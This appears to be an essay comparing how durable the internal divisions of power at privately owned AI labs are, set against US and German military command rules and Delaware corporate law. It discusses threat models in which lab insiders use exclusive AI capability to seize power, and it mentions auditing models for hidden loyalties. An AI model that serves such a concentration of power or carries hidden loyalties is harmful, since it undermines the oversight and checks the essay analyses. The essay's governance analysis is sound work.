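# Private Ownership of AI Labs and the Durability of Divided Power

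## What does it mean to divide power over a dangerous technology?

Power is divided when no one person or office can use a dangerous capability alone. Democracies divide power over their armed forces by having one office keep the weapons, another build and maintain them, and a third give the order to fire. Constitutions and statutes keep these offices separate. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pose a similar problem under a different body of law. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are owned privately rather than by a state. Any division of power within these companies depends on corporate documents, special classes of stock and the legal duties of directors, much of which owners and directors can change.

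The worry is that a lab's insiders could misuse its technology. If a lab builds a system far better than anything its rivals or any government has at breaking into computers, planning campaigns or designing weapons, the few people who control it could use it for their own ends, and perhaps nobody could refuse them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems in-house, says companies may acquire abilities in intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that used to belong to governments, "without the accompanying democratic checks and balances". The concern has also spread well beyond specialists. In an interview with The Economist, summarised in Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’* (December 2026), Bill Gates named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI as people with extraordinary power over the technology.

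### Why insiders' exclusive access matters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove a check on coups. Until now, anyone trying to seize a state has needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. A leader with AI systems able to do the same work would not need them. One danger the paper describes is that senior people in an AI project or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman ability in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build up their power until a takeover became feasible. This danger depends largely on exclusivity, because legislators, courts and rival companies with systems of the same quality could spot the scheme and defend themselves, whereas a group with sole access would face opponents whose systems are a generation behind.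 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such a gap could open quickly once AI systems do most AI research, since the leading project could use its better systems to extend its lead. They therefore recommend that labs share their strongest systems with several independent parties, enforce rules against misuse, and audit models for hidden loyalties.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on forecasts, and the current state of the industry is partly evidence against it. Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability, but she considers this balance precarious, especially if AI research speeds itself up. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forum writer nonplus (2026) estimated the probability of different routes. Assuming that superintelligence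 arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, nonplus gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Company leaders account for only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. As nonplus admits, these are gut estimates fed into a simple model, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

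One of the two largest routes on that list nonetheless pairs a democratic head of government with a leading AI company. If a president needed a lab's cooperation, success would depend partly on whether anyone inside the lab could refuse. The lab's internal division of power therefore matters even to someone who fears governments more than companies.

Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, because labs use their newest models in-house before anyone else does. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the companies acknowledge running tens of thousands of AI agents internally at once, and OpenAI has reported 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. *Handoff* describes a gradual transfer of research work to these agents until humans no longer direct, execute, review or authorise any of it. This matters to the coup argument because each person who leaves the process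 is one fewer who could object. Caution can also lead labs to restrict access. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed ...* (2026) relayed an Axios account of staff debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Such a policy would protect the public from misuse by outsiders but leave insiders as the only users.

### Custody, provision and command

Looking after a weapon involves custody (holding the capability), provision (supplying and maintaining it), and command (deciding on its use). For an American nuclear missile in its silo, the Air Force has custody, and its crews guard the missile and sit at the launch console. The National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the Department of Energy, supplies and maintains the warhead with money that Congress appropriates. The president has command. The crew cannot launch without codes from above, the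 warhead engineers have no launch console, and the president does not physically control the missile. But no other office can legally veto a president's order, so the arrangement guards much better against a rogue officer than against a rogue president.

The match with an AI lab is rough. The lab has custody of the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. It has to guard them because anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Provision comes from investors, who supply money, and from cloud companies and chip makers, who supply computing power. These groups overlap. Microsoft has supplied OpenAI with both, and Amazon and Google have done the same for Anthropic. The chief executive and senior staff have command, meaning they decide whether to train a model, use it internally or release it, under a board of directors. *Final Authority in AI Governance*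 (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, under which the company sets the thresholds, writes the risk reports, conducts the executive review and decides on deployment.

One company therefore has both custody and command, which the military example assigns to different offices. Theft can also be harder to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place, while stealing a warhead leaves an empty silo.

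An AI lab looks more divided than an army in who supplies what it needs to operate. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain that runs from the model to the compute, the application and the deployment, and finds that no organisation holds all of it. A cloud company could in principle switch off a lab's servers, but this protects the public only if the company knows what the lab is doing, and it may well not know how the lab uses its model internally. Insiders also don't need the whole chain, because with the weights and the computing power already under contract, they could run the model without any outside customer.

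### The rules that hold a division in place

A constitution is a country's highest law. Amending the American one normally takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and a division of power set by statute lasts until the legislature repeals it.

Companies have their own ranking of rules. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, ranks highest. The company files it with the state where it incorporates, usually Delaware for large American firms. The bylaws rank below the charter, cover matters such as how directors meet and vote, and are easier to change. Company policy ranks lowest, and management or the board can adopt and replace it. The drafters of a charter can make its terms hard to amend, for instance by requiring a supermajority vote of 75% or 85%.

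Stockholders elect a company's directors and vote on major changes. The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive. Directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and with care. A controlling stockholder, meaning a person or group with enough votes to decide stockholder matters or dominate the board, also owes them a fiduciary duty. These duties are not owed to the public, so someone injured by a lab's model cannot sue the lab's directors for disloyalty, though they may have other claims against the company.

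A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Delaware law requires directors to weigh the public's interest but gives members of the public no right to sue when directors weigh it badly.

### Four questions about durability

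A division of power can work well for years and still be easy to abolish. Four questions test how easy:

- Who can change the rule?
- Whose outside consent does a change need? Outside consent means approval from someone whom the people seeking the change do not control. In a company, those people are the owners and managers.
- Whom must they tell, and before or after the change?
- Who can enforce the rule in court? Lawyers call the right to bring such a case standing.

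For example, a base commander might set a two-key rule by memo, so that nobody can open the weapons store unless two officers each turn a key. If Congress later puts the same rule into a statute, the locks and the officers stay the same.

| Question | The rule in a memo | The rule in a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The commander, or any successor, in an afternoon | Congress |
| Whose outside consent? | Nobody's | Both houses, plus the president unless two-thirds of each house override a veto |
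| Whom must they tell? | The guards on duty | The public, since Congress publishes its bills and laws |
| Who can enforce it in court? | Nobody can sue to keep the memo in force | Prosecutors, if Congress made a breach a crime; most outsiders lack standing |

Replacing the memo with the statute mainly changes the second officer's position. Under the memo, a commander who demands both keys is in effect rewriting the rule, so an officer who refuses is disobeying. Under the statute, the same demand is unlawful, and the officer has a defence for refusing. The statute improves enforcement less than one might expect, because courts would seldom hear a case brought by an ordinary citizen who learned of a breach.

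The rules that divide power over a dangerous technology are not always written into statute. In a Minuteman missile crew, each of two officers can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes, and the slots for the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Yet the Air Force sets out its two-person concept in its own instruction, which is closer to an internal memo than to a statute. The division of power can also change without the public being told. From the 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without a fresh order, and the public got official confirmation only in 1998, when the government declassified his instructions.

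The four questions measure legal durability, which is only part of what determines whether a rule lasts. The title of Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* comes from James Madison's doubt that written limits alone could restrain people who want power. Ball, who works at OpenAI but presents the view as his own, reads the American founders as having relied on rival centres of power that check one another, and thinks AI calls for a similar balance. For a lab, this means a consent requirement does little if the body that must consent lacks information, money or the will to refuse.

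### The claim under test

No statute now divides power inside an AI lab. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that legal obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system, and that companies are required to disclose little about internal use. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that US federal policy relies on a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies examine models before release. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) notes that the accord President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed in September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

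No statute divides power inside an AI lab, so private ownership cannot have weakened such a division, and the claim has to be conditional. If a privately owned lab copied a military division of power into its charter, bylaws or policies, that division would be less durable than a statutory one, because the lab's owners and directors could undo it with less outside consent, less notice and less risk of a lawsuit.

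A charter that owners could not amend without approval from a body they do not control would count against the claim, as would evidence that governments routinely get around their own statutes. It also matters whether ownership is the cause. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces a September 2026 exchange in which Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. A state-owned lab whose two-key rule existed only in an official's memo would do as badly on all four questions as a company that kept the rule in a policy document.

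## What keeps military command divided in a democracy?

The American armed forces are the usual example of divided power over dangerous weapons, but the rules that divide that power vary greatly in strength. Changing some requires a constitutional amendment, while the president can set others aside with a signature because Congress wrote that option into the statute.

### Congress raises the forces and the president commands them

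Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy and make the rules that govern both. Article II makes the president commander in chief. The president therefore commands an army that only Congress can legally create, and Congress cannot direct it in battle. The president also needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officers and the civilian secretaries who run the military departments.

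The U.S. Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Since the whole House of Representatives faces election every two years, each new House gets a say. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in *Federalist No. 26* as a way to make legislators regularly reconsider whether to keep a standing army.

Most laws stay in force until a majority repeals them, but an army's funding runs out unless a majority renews it, so the army's supporters are the ones who need the votes. A president can veto a bill that restricts the army, but cannot veto Congress's refusal to fund it.

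Congress has used its control of military spending to end a campaign. In 1973 it barred spending on combat in Indochina after 15 August, and American bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. But the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding never covered the navy, and since 1904 attorneys general have read it as covering an army's upkeep rather than its weapons, so Congress commonly lets the Pentagon spend aircraft money over three years. Presidents can also redirect money that Congress has already approved. In 2019, after Congress gave President Trump much less than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, he used transfer powers in existing statutes to shift billions of dollars from military accounts to the wall. The Supreme Court let spending go ahead while a lawsuit continued.

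### The offices that supply troops do not command them

Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 1986, after the services had coordinated badly in the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 and in the invasion of Grenada in 1983. The act more clearly separated the people who prepare forces from the people who use them. Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, orders go from the president to the defence secretary, then to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters responsible for operations in one region, such as Europe, or for one function, such as nuclear deterrence.

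The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force are not in the operational chain of command. Under sections 7013, 8013 and 9013 of Title 10, they recruit, organise, train and equip the forces. They assign units to the combatant commands when the defence secretary tells them to, and keep control of the rest. So the Air Force secretary pays for, staffs and trains a bomber squadron that a combatant commander would send to war.

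Section 152 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code ranks the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff above every other officer but bars him from exercising military command. The president may send orders through the chairman, and the defence secretary may ask him to oversee the combatant commands, but under section 163 neither task gives him authority to command. Congress wanted to avoid a single general staff with control of all the forces, and section 155 forbids the chairman's staff to operate as one.

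The president can make exceptions to much of this. Section 162 sets out a chain of command that applies "unless otherwise directed by the President". A new chairman must have served as vice chairman, head of a service or combatant commander, unless the president finds that the national interest requires a waiver. Trump used that waiver in 2025 for Dan Caine, a retired three-star general who had held none of those posts. The Senate still had to confirm Caine, and did. In December 2018, Trump created a new combatant command, Space Command, by memorandum. He told the defence secretary to notify Congress and recommend officers for the Senate to confirm, but he did not need a vote of Congress to create the command.

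The US defence secretary must be a civilian, and recently retired officers may not take the post for several years after leaving active duty. Only Congress can waive this rule. It passed special acts to do so for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021, so the need for its consent has not yet blocked a president's choice.

Goldwater-Nichols is weaker evidence for divided power than it first appears, partly because its sponsors mainly wanted the services to fight better together. The act makes it hard for an ambitious general to gather both troops and the authority to use them. But it does little to restrain a president and a defence secretary who agree, because the service secretaries and the combatant commanders all answer to them.

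### How the armed forces got custody of the bomb

The U.S. Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and an early bill would have left officers with a large role in atomic energy after the war. Scientists lobbied against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. From January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members, made and held the weapons, so a military commander who wanted a bomb would have had to get it from people outside the armed forces.

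In July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the atomic bombs to the military. Truman refused. By Forrestal's account, he did not want some dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one.

Truman could refuse in 1948 because Section 6 of the act let the president decide whether the commission should deliver weapons to the armed forces, in whatever quantities and for whatever use he thought national defence required. He used the same power to start ending civilian custody in April 1951, during the Korean War and days before he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, when he ordered the commission to hand nine nuclear cores to the Air Force. Crews then stored a bomb's core separately and inserted it before use. President Eisenhower transferred far more, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held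 most of the stockpile. President Johnson transferred the last finished weapons from civilian custody in 1967.

The president ordered these transfers under the act's delivery clause, without needing a vote of Congress. Congress kept the clause when it rewrote the act in 1954, and the clause is still in force. Repealing civilian custody would have required a statute, with public debate and a recorded vote, but the public learned little about how many weapons were transferred by presidential order.

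The presidents had practical reasons. Civilians could keep the core apart from the bomb only while the two were separate objects, and in the later 1950s engineers began sealing the core inside the weapon. Nor can another agency keep a warhead in its vault when the warhead is on a missile ready to launch within minutes. The rule gave way partly because new technology made it harder to keep, and the law let the president decide when it had become too hard.

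In 1962 President Kennedy restored something like the old division by ordering coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A unit could then hold a weapon but not arm it without a code from above. The locks restrain the unit but not the president, whom civilian custody might have restrained if the commissioners had been able to refuse his order.

Production of nuclear weapons has stayed in civilian hands, under the National Nuclear Security Administration, a descendant of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows the president to authorise the Defense Department to manufacture the weapons, though not to produce plutonium or enriched uranium on any scale. No president has moved production to the Defense Department. The expertise is in the weapons laboratories, and Congress funds warheads through the Energy Department, so a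 president who wanted to move production would have to ask Congress for the money.

### Germany requires two-thirds of both chambers

Germany added most of its rules on military command to its constitution, the Basic Law, when it rearmed in the 1950s. The drafters had a recent example to consider from February 1938, when Hitler took personal command of the armed forces and abolished the war ministry by decree.

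Article 65a of Germany's Basic Law gives command of the armed forces to the defence minister in peacetime. Article 115b passes command to the chancellor in a "state of defence", when an armed attack is under way or imminent. The chancellor cannot normally declare a state of defence alone. Under Article 115a, the government must ask the Bundestag, the elected chamber, which decides by two-thirds of the votes cast. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must also consent. If an attack has already begun and parliament cannot act in time, the Basic Law treats the declaration as made.

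Article 45b of Germany's Basic Law requires the Bundestag to appoint a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, who protects soldiers' rights and helps members oversee the military. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through a superior. The commissioner has no command authority, but gives parliament a source of information that the defence minister does not control.

Changing any of this requires an amendment that expressly alters the text of the Basic Law. Under Article 79, the amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and two-thirds of the Bundesrat's votes. An American president can direct a different chain of command under section 162, but a German chancellor who wanted to do so in peacetime would usually need votes from the opposition and from state governments led by other parties.

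German law also lets more people sue over military deployments. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court held, in cases brought by parliamentary groups, that the government needs the Bundestag's approval for armed missions abroad. In the United States, individual members of Congress can rarely sue over such questions, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that a general loss of legislative power does not give a member standing.

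A constitutional rule that takes a two-thirds vote to change can still be changed quickly. In March 2025 the parties negotiating Germany's next government wanted to exempt much defence spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing. They lacked two-thirds in the newly elected Bundestag, so they called back the outgoing one, and both chambers approved the amendment within about three weeks of the announcement. The amendment didn't affect the command rules, but it shows that a two-thirds requirement protects them only if opponents of a change hold enough seats on the day of the vote. Germany has also never declared a state of defence and has no nuclear weapons of its own, so nobody knows how Articles 115a and 115b would work if a leader had only minutes to decide.

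### What a defence secretary would have to do

An American defence secretary would need someone's agreement at each step to combine custody of the land-based nuclear missiles with the power to decide when to fire them.

| Step | What the secretary needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the missile units from the general who leads Strategic Command to an officer who reports directly to the secretary | The secretary's own order, under transfer procedures that the president has approved | The president |
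| Replace the general, who objects | A presidential decision to reassign the general, then a successor | The president; the Senate can reject the successor but cannot reinstate the general |
| Gain the power to order a launch | A delegation from the president | The president; launch crews would reject an order without valid codes |
| Stop depending on the Energy Department for warheads | Presidential authorisation to manufacture them, and money | The president, or Congress by refusing the money |

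A secretary who acted against the president's wishes would get nowhere, since the president could reverse the first step and withhold the third.

With the president's support, the secretary could complete the first and third steps without agreement from anyone outside the executive branch. The Senate would vote only on the new general, and an acting commander could fill the post until then. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but a refusal would be hard to justify if the president had signed the papers and the statute allowed it. Congress could pass a law to undo the merger, but would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A majority in just one house could refuse money in the next annual budget, though that could take months and might also harm forces that Congress wants to keep.

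The fourth step takes longer to have an effect. American warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by about half every twelve years, and the Energy Department replaces it. A custodian without that supply would still have usable weapons for some time.

No other office can legally veto a US president's order to launch nuclear weapons. The president may consult advisers, proves his identity with a code, and gives an order that the Pentagon's command centre passes to the crews. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order were illegal and offer lawful alternatives. But this was one officer's promise, and the president could have dismissed him.

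Officials have sometimes tried to add a check that the law does not provide. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told command-centre officers in January 2021 to include him in any nuclear launch procedure. Milley later told Congress that he had not tried to put himself in the chain of command, which section 152 would have prohibited.

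Defenders of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons argue that there may be no time to get a second person's approval. A missile from Russia could arrive in about thirty minutes, and one from a nearby submarine sooner, so the United States might be unable to respond if that person could not be found. An adversary that knew this might also be more tempted to strike first. The argument is much weaker for a first strike by the United States, when there is usually time to get approval. For that reason, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed barring only first strikes made without a declaration of war from Congress. Congress has not passed their bill.

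### The National Guard cases

The courts have recently tested the division of command over the National Guard, though nobody has taken the nuclear rules to trial. Guard units normally answer to their state's governor, but the president can take command of them, or "federalise" them, under conditions set by Congress. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) lists the three conditions in section 12406 of Title 10: a foreign invasion or the danger of one, a rebellion or the danger of one, or the president's inability to execute federal law "with the regular forces".

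In June 2025, after protests over immigration enforcement in Los Angeles, Trump federalised about 4,000 California guardsmen against Governor Gavin Newsom's wishes. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), the troops deployed on 8 June, California sued the next day, and the court ruled against the president on 12 June. A week later, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel suspended that ruling in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), and the troops stayed. The panel applied a standard of review that left courts very little room to question the president's reasons.

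In October 2025 Trump relied on the third condition to federalise 300 Illinois guardsmen and send Texas guardsmen to Chicago. The decisive ruling was *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused on 23 December to let that deployment go ahead. The justices read "regular forces" as probably meaning the regular military, so a president would have to show that even the army could not execute the law. That test makes sense only where the army may lawfully enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 normally forbids.

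The government had answered that the president has inherent power to use troops to protect federal staff and buildings, and that this complies with the 1878 act because such protection does not count as executing the laws. The justices reasoned that, if so, protection could hardly count as executing the laws under section 12406 either. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected in dissent that Illinois had given up the argument about "regular forces" in the lower courts and that the majority had revived it.

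The troops received orders to leave Los Angeles that December. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reported that on 23 October 2026 the three appeal judges who had let the California deployment proceed ruled against it, two to one. The majority held that the president had exceeded his statutory authority and intruded on Congress's constitutional power to call out the militia. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, thought the panel should not have ruled because the administration wanted to drop its appeal, according to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. California's attorney general saw the attempted withdrawal as a way to keep the option of such deployments open.

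The statute constrained the president, but slowly. Troops remained in Los Angeles for about six months, and the ruling that their deployment was probably unlawful came more than a year after it began. Somin notes that the ruling had little immediate effect. It matters mainly for future cases, because if a president tries the same thing in California, courts now have a precedent for giving his judgement only limited deference.

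The cases also left the president other legal grounds for using troops at home. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in Illinois on narrower grounds, pointed out that the Court had not addressed the Insurrection Act, which gives the president wider power to use troops domestically, and had not disturbed the president's long-asserted constitutional power to protect federal property with the regular army. He thought the ruling might lead presidents to use the army more and the Guard less. If he is right, a ruling that protected the governors could also put more soldiers under the president's direct command on American streets.

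Washington, D.C. has no governor, and the National Guard deployment that Trump ordered there in August 2025 has continued despite a legal challenge. The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026) reported that nearly 3,000 troops were still there in October 2026 and that the deployment had been extended through January 2029. A lower court found the deployment illegal, but an appeals court suspended that decision in December 2025, partly because the city had not identified a continuing injury to its legal interests. Another panel heard the case on 14 October 2026 and has no deadline for its ruling, according to Fox 5 DC's *Appeals court weighs President Trump's power to deploy National Guard in DC*.

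Consent rules can also be empty. The District of Columbia's code lets the mayor call for the National Guard's help in a riot, but it also lets the local US marshal do so. The president appoints the marshal, so the required request can come from an official who isn't independent of the president.

### How the military rules answer the four questions

| Rule | Who can change it? | Whose outside consent? | Whom must they tell? | Who can enforce it in court? |
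|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command, section 162 | Congress can rewrite it; the president can direct otherwise | Nobody's, if the president directs otherwise | Nobody, under section 162 itself | Probably nobody |
| Civilian custody of nuclear weapons from 1947 | Congress, or the president by ordering delivery | Nobody's, if the president ordered delivery | The commission, which had to hand the weapons over | Probably nobody |
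| Governors' command of the Guard, section 12406 | Congress; the president can take over if a condition holds | Nobody's, if a condition holds | The governor, through whom the order must pass | The state |
| German command, Articles 65a and 115b | Two-thirds of each chamber | Usually the opposition's and some state governments' | The public, through the official law gazette | Parliamentary groups and state governments |

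The American rules on the chain of command and the custody of nuclear weapons are the two closest to the problem of an AI lab, but on paper they give weak answers to the last three questions. The president could change who held the bombs with little or no outside consent. A company charter that nobody could amend without the approval of a truly independent body would set a stricter consent rule than the Atomic Energy Act did.

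The National Guard rule did better in court largely because a governor lost something of his own when the president took his troops, and he had state lawyers to contest it. Nobody had a comparable claim when Truman and Eisenhower transferred nuclear weapons to military custody. The Atomic Energy Commission members who lost custody were presidential appointees, and the law required them to hand over the weapons when the president ordered it.

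The strongest American check is Congress's control of military funding, which comes from the Constitution rather than from Title 10. A president can redirect the chain of command, waive the qualifications for its senior posts and take custody of every warhead, but still needs money from Congress each year to pay the people who guard the warheads.

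## Who can rewrite the rules inside a private AI company?

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporate statute governs how each can change its own rules. The statute lets a company make a rule very hard or very easy to change. For example, a ban on using an untested model could be in a charter that can be amended only with at least 85% of stockholders' votes, or in a policy that three directors can quickly cancel.

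### Boards, bylaws and charters

Section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the charter provides otherwise. A majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can carry a vote. The board can delegate most of its powers to committees of directors, but a committee may not change the bylaws or propose a charter amendment to stockholders. A safety committee therefore cannot use either method to protect itself.

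Stockholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove any director without cause. They usually need cause if the directors serve staggered terms, with only some seats up for election each year. And if the charter lets one class of stock elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. A company can therefore create a class with a single share, give it to an outsider, and let only that outsider elect certain directors or remove them without cause. OpenAI's special voting rights and Anthropic's Class T stock both rely on class rights of this kind.

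Section 109 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets stockholders change the bylaws. A charter may give directors the same power, and most charters do.

Changing the charter takes more steps, set out in section 242 of the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* subchapter. Only the board can start the process, by passing a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The company then files the amendment with the state, which makes it public.

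Section 102(b)(4) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter require a supermajority vote, and under section 242 stockholders can repeal an 85% rule only with 85% of the votes. Section 242 also gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that harms its special rights. Delaware's Supreme Court reads that protection narrowly. In January 2024 it held that owners of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap had no right to a separate vote on amendments that limited suits against officers, because the ability to sue was not specific to their class. By the same reasoning, investors with their own class of stock would get no automatic class vote on abolishing a safety committee.

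Section 102(d) lets a charter provision depend on a decision made outside the company. For example, a lab's charter could bar it from deploying a model until a named institute certifies the model. Stockholders could still delete the clause by an ordinary vote unless the charter required a supermajority or a class vote.

Section 110 lets a board adopt emergency bylaws that override the charter during an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster or another catastrophe. The bylaws may include whatever is practical and necessary for the emergency, and stockholders can repeal them. The section is mainly meant to keep companies running when directors cannot gather, and a court would probably resist a board that used it to suspend a safety rule. A board might still be tempted to try this during a disaster caused by AI.

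### One veto in four documents

Suppose a lab's rules forbid anyone to use a new model internally until a safety committee of three directors approves it. The founder, who is also chief executive, holds 45% of the votes. A partner holds 15%, employees hold 15% and investment funds hold 25%. The founder wants to abolish the committee's veto.

| Where the veto is | What the founder needs | Who can stop it |
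|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A majority of directors at one meeting | Most of the board |
| Bylaws | The board alone, if the charter lets directors amend bylaws; otherwise a majority of the votes at a stockholder meeting | Most of the board, or the other three groups if they all turn up |
| Charter, amendable by majority | A board resolution, and any one of the other groups | Most of the board, or the other three groups together |
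| Charter, amendable by at least 85% | A board resolution, the funds, and either the partner or the employees | Most of the board; the funds alone; the partner and employees together |

When the veto is in a policy, the stockholders' votes matter only indirectly. The founder and any one of the other groups together have the majority needed to remove directors who refuse to cancel the veto.

Putting the veto in the bylaws gives limited protection. Under Delaware's default rule, a bylaw change needs a majority of the votes present at the meeting, so the founder could pass one alone if holders of more than 10% of the votes stayed away. The veto might also be invalid, because under section 141 only the statute or the charter can take decisions away from the board, and in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008) Delaware's Supreme Court rejected a bylaw that could have forced directors to breach their duties. A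 board that wanted to ignore the committee could argue that the bylaw never bound it. A sounder bylaw, which section 141 allows, would require a unanimous board vote before anyone uses a new model, but it would give every director, including the founder, a veto.

A controlling stockholder has used the bylaws to overrule a committee. In 2019, independent directors of the American retailer Sears Hometown were preparing to liquidate part of the company. Eddie Lampert, who controlled most of the votes, signed a written consent that removed two of them and amended the bylaws to make liquidation much harder. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held in 2024 that Lampert owed the other stockholders duties when he did this, but had met them because he reasonably believed liquidation would destroy value. A founder who sincerely thought a safety committee was ruining the company could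 make a similar argument.

If a majority can amend the charter, the founder and the partner have enough votes to do it, since together they hold 60%. They cannot propose the amendment themselves, but they can replace a board that refuses to. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware lets stockholders act by written consent instead of at a meeting, so the two could remove the objecting directors, elect replacements and approve the amendment in a day, and tell everyone else afterward. But the partner, employees and funds together hold 55%, enough to elect a board that dismisses the founder.

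Under the 85% charter, the funds can block abolition alone, because the founder, partner and employees together have only 75%. The partner, with 15%, cannot, because the other groups hold exactly 85%. If the charter instead required *more than* 85%, the partner could block abolition too. Even under "at least 85%", a coalition without the partner would fail if one employee did not vote.

The funds are owners, so their approval is still not outside consent in the sense used here. They would probably judge the veto partly by its effect on the value of their shares, and the founder could offer them something in return for their votes. But an 85% rule lets a founder who believes in the veto protect it, because nobody can reach 85% without the founder's 45%.

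### Getting around a locked charter

The founder could leave the veto in place and change who exercises it. If ordinary stockholders elect the committee's members, the founder and the partner can replace them with people who approve everything. An 85% rule is therefore weak if it protects the committee's power but not its membership. Giving a separate class of stock the right to elect those directors closes this gap.

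A merger can also replace a company's charter, and it normally needs only a majority vote of stockholders. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court held that preferred stockholders had no class vote on a merger that ended their rights, because their charter provision did not clearly cover mergers. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the state's Supreme Court upheld a class vote because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A lab whose charter omitted such words could lose its safety committee in a merger presented as a routine reorganisation.

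The board could also dilute the opposition by issuing shares. The founder and partner have 60% of the votes, and their side would pass 85% if the board issued its members about 167 new votes for every 100 existing ones. Under *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), Delaware courts can set aside a lawful step that insiders take for an improper purpose, but someone would have to sue and prove the purpose. Alternatively, the company could move the model's weights into a subsidiary that has no safety committee, unless the parent's charter covers its subsidiaries.

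Stockholders can at least sue if the company breaches a charter rule. Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law also lets a stockholder ask a court to stop the company from acting beyond its powers, and lets the state's attorney general sue to stop unauthorised business. But most charters allow any lawful business, so these suits are rare. A lab that wanted the attorney general to be able to enforce its safety rule would have to write the rule as a limit on the company's powers.

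### What directors owe to stockholders and the public

Courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made honestly, on good information and without a personal stake. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, calls this the business judgment rule. Section 102(b)(7) of that law also lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A board that abolished a safety committee after hearing from experts would face little risk from an ordinary lawsuit.

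Investors have sometimes sued directors for putting a mission ahead of money. Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, was an ordinary Delaware corporation, but its two controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. eBay owned about 28% of it. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board to adopt several defensive measures, which they said protected the site's culture. One made it very costly for eBay to buy more stock or sell its stake as a block. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck that measure down, holding that directors of a for-profit company cannot use such a defence to avoid increasing its value for stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster could still run a modest business without charging for more advertisements, as long as they did not use the company's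 powers against a minority investor for the sake of the mission.

The directors of a PBC have a better answer to an investor like eBay. Their balancing duty, in section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, lets them defend a costly safety committee on the ground that it serves the public.

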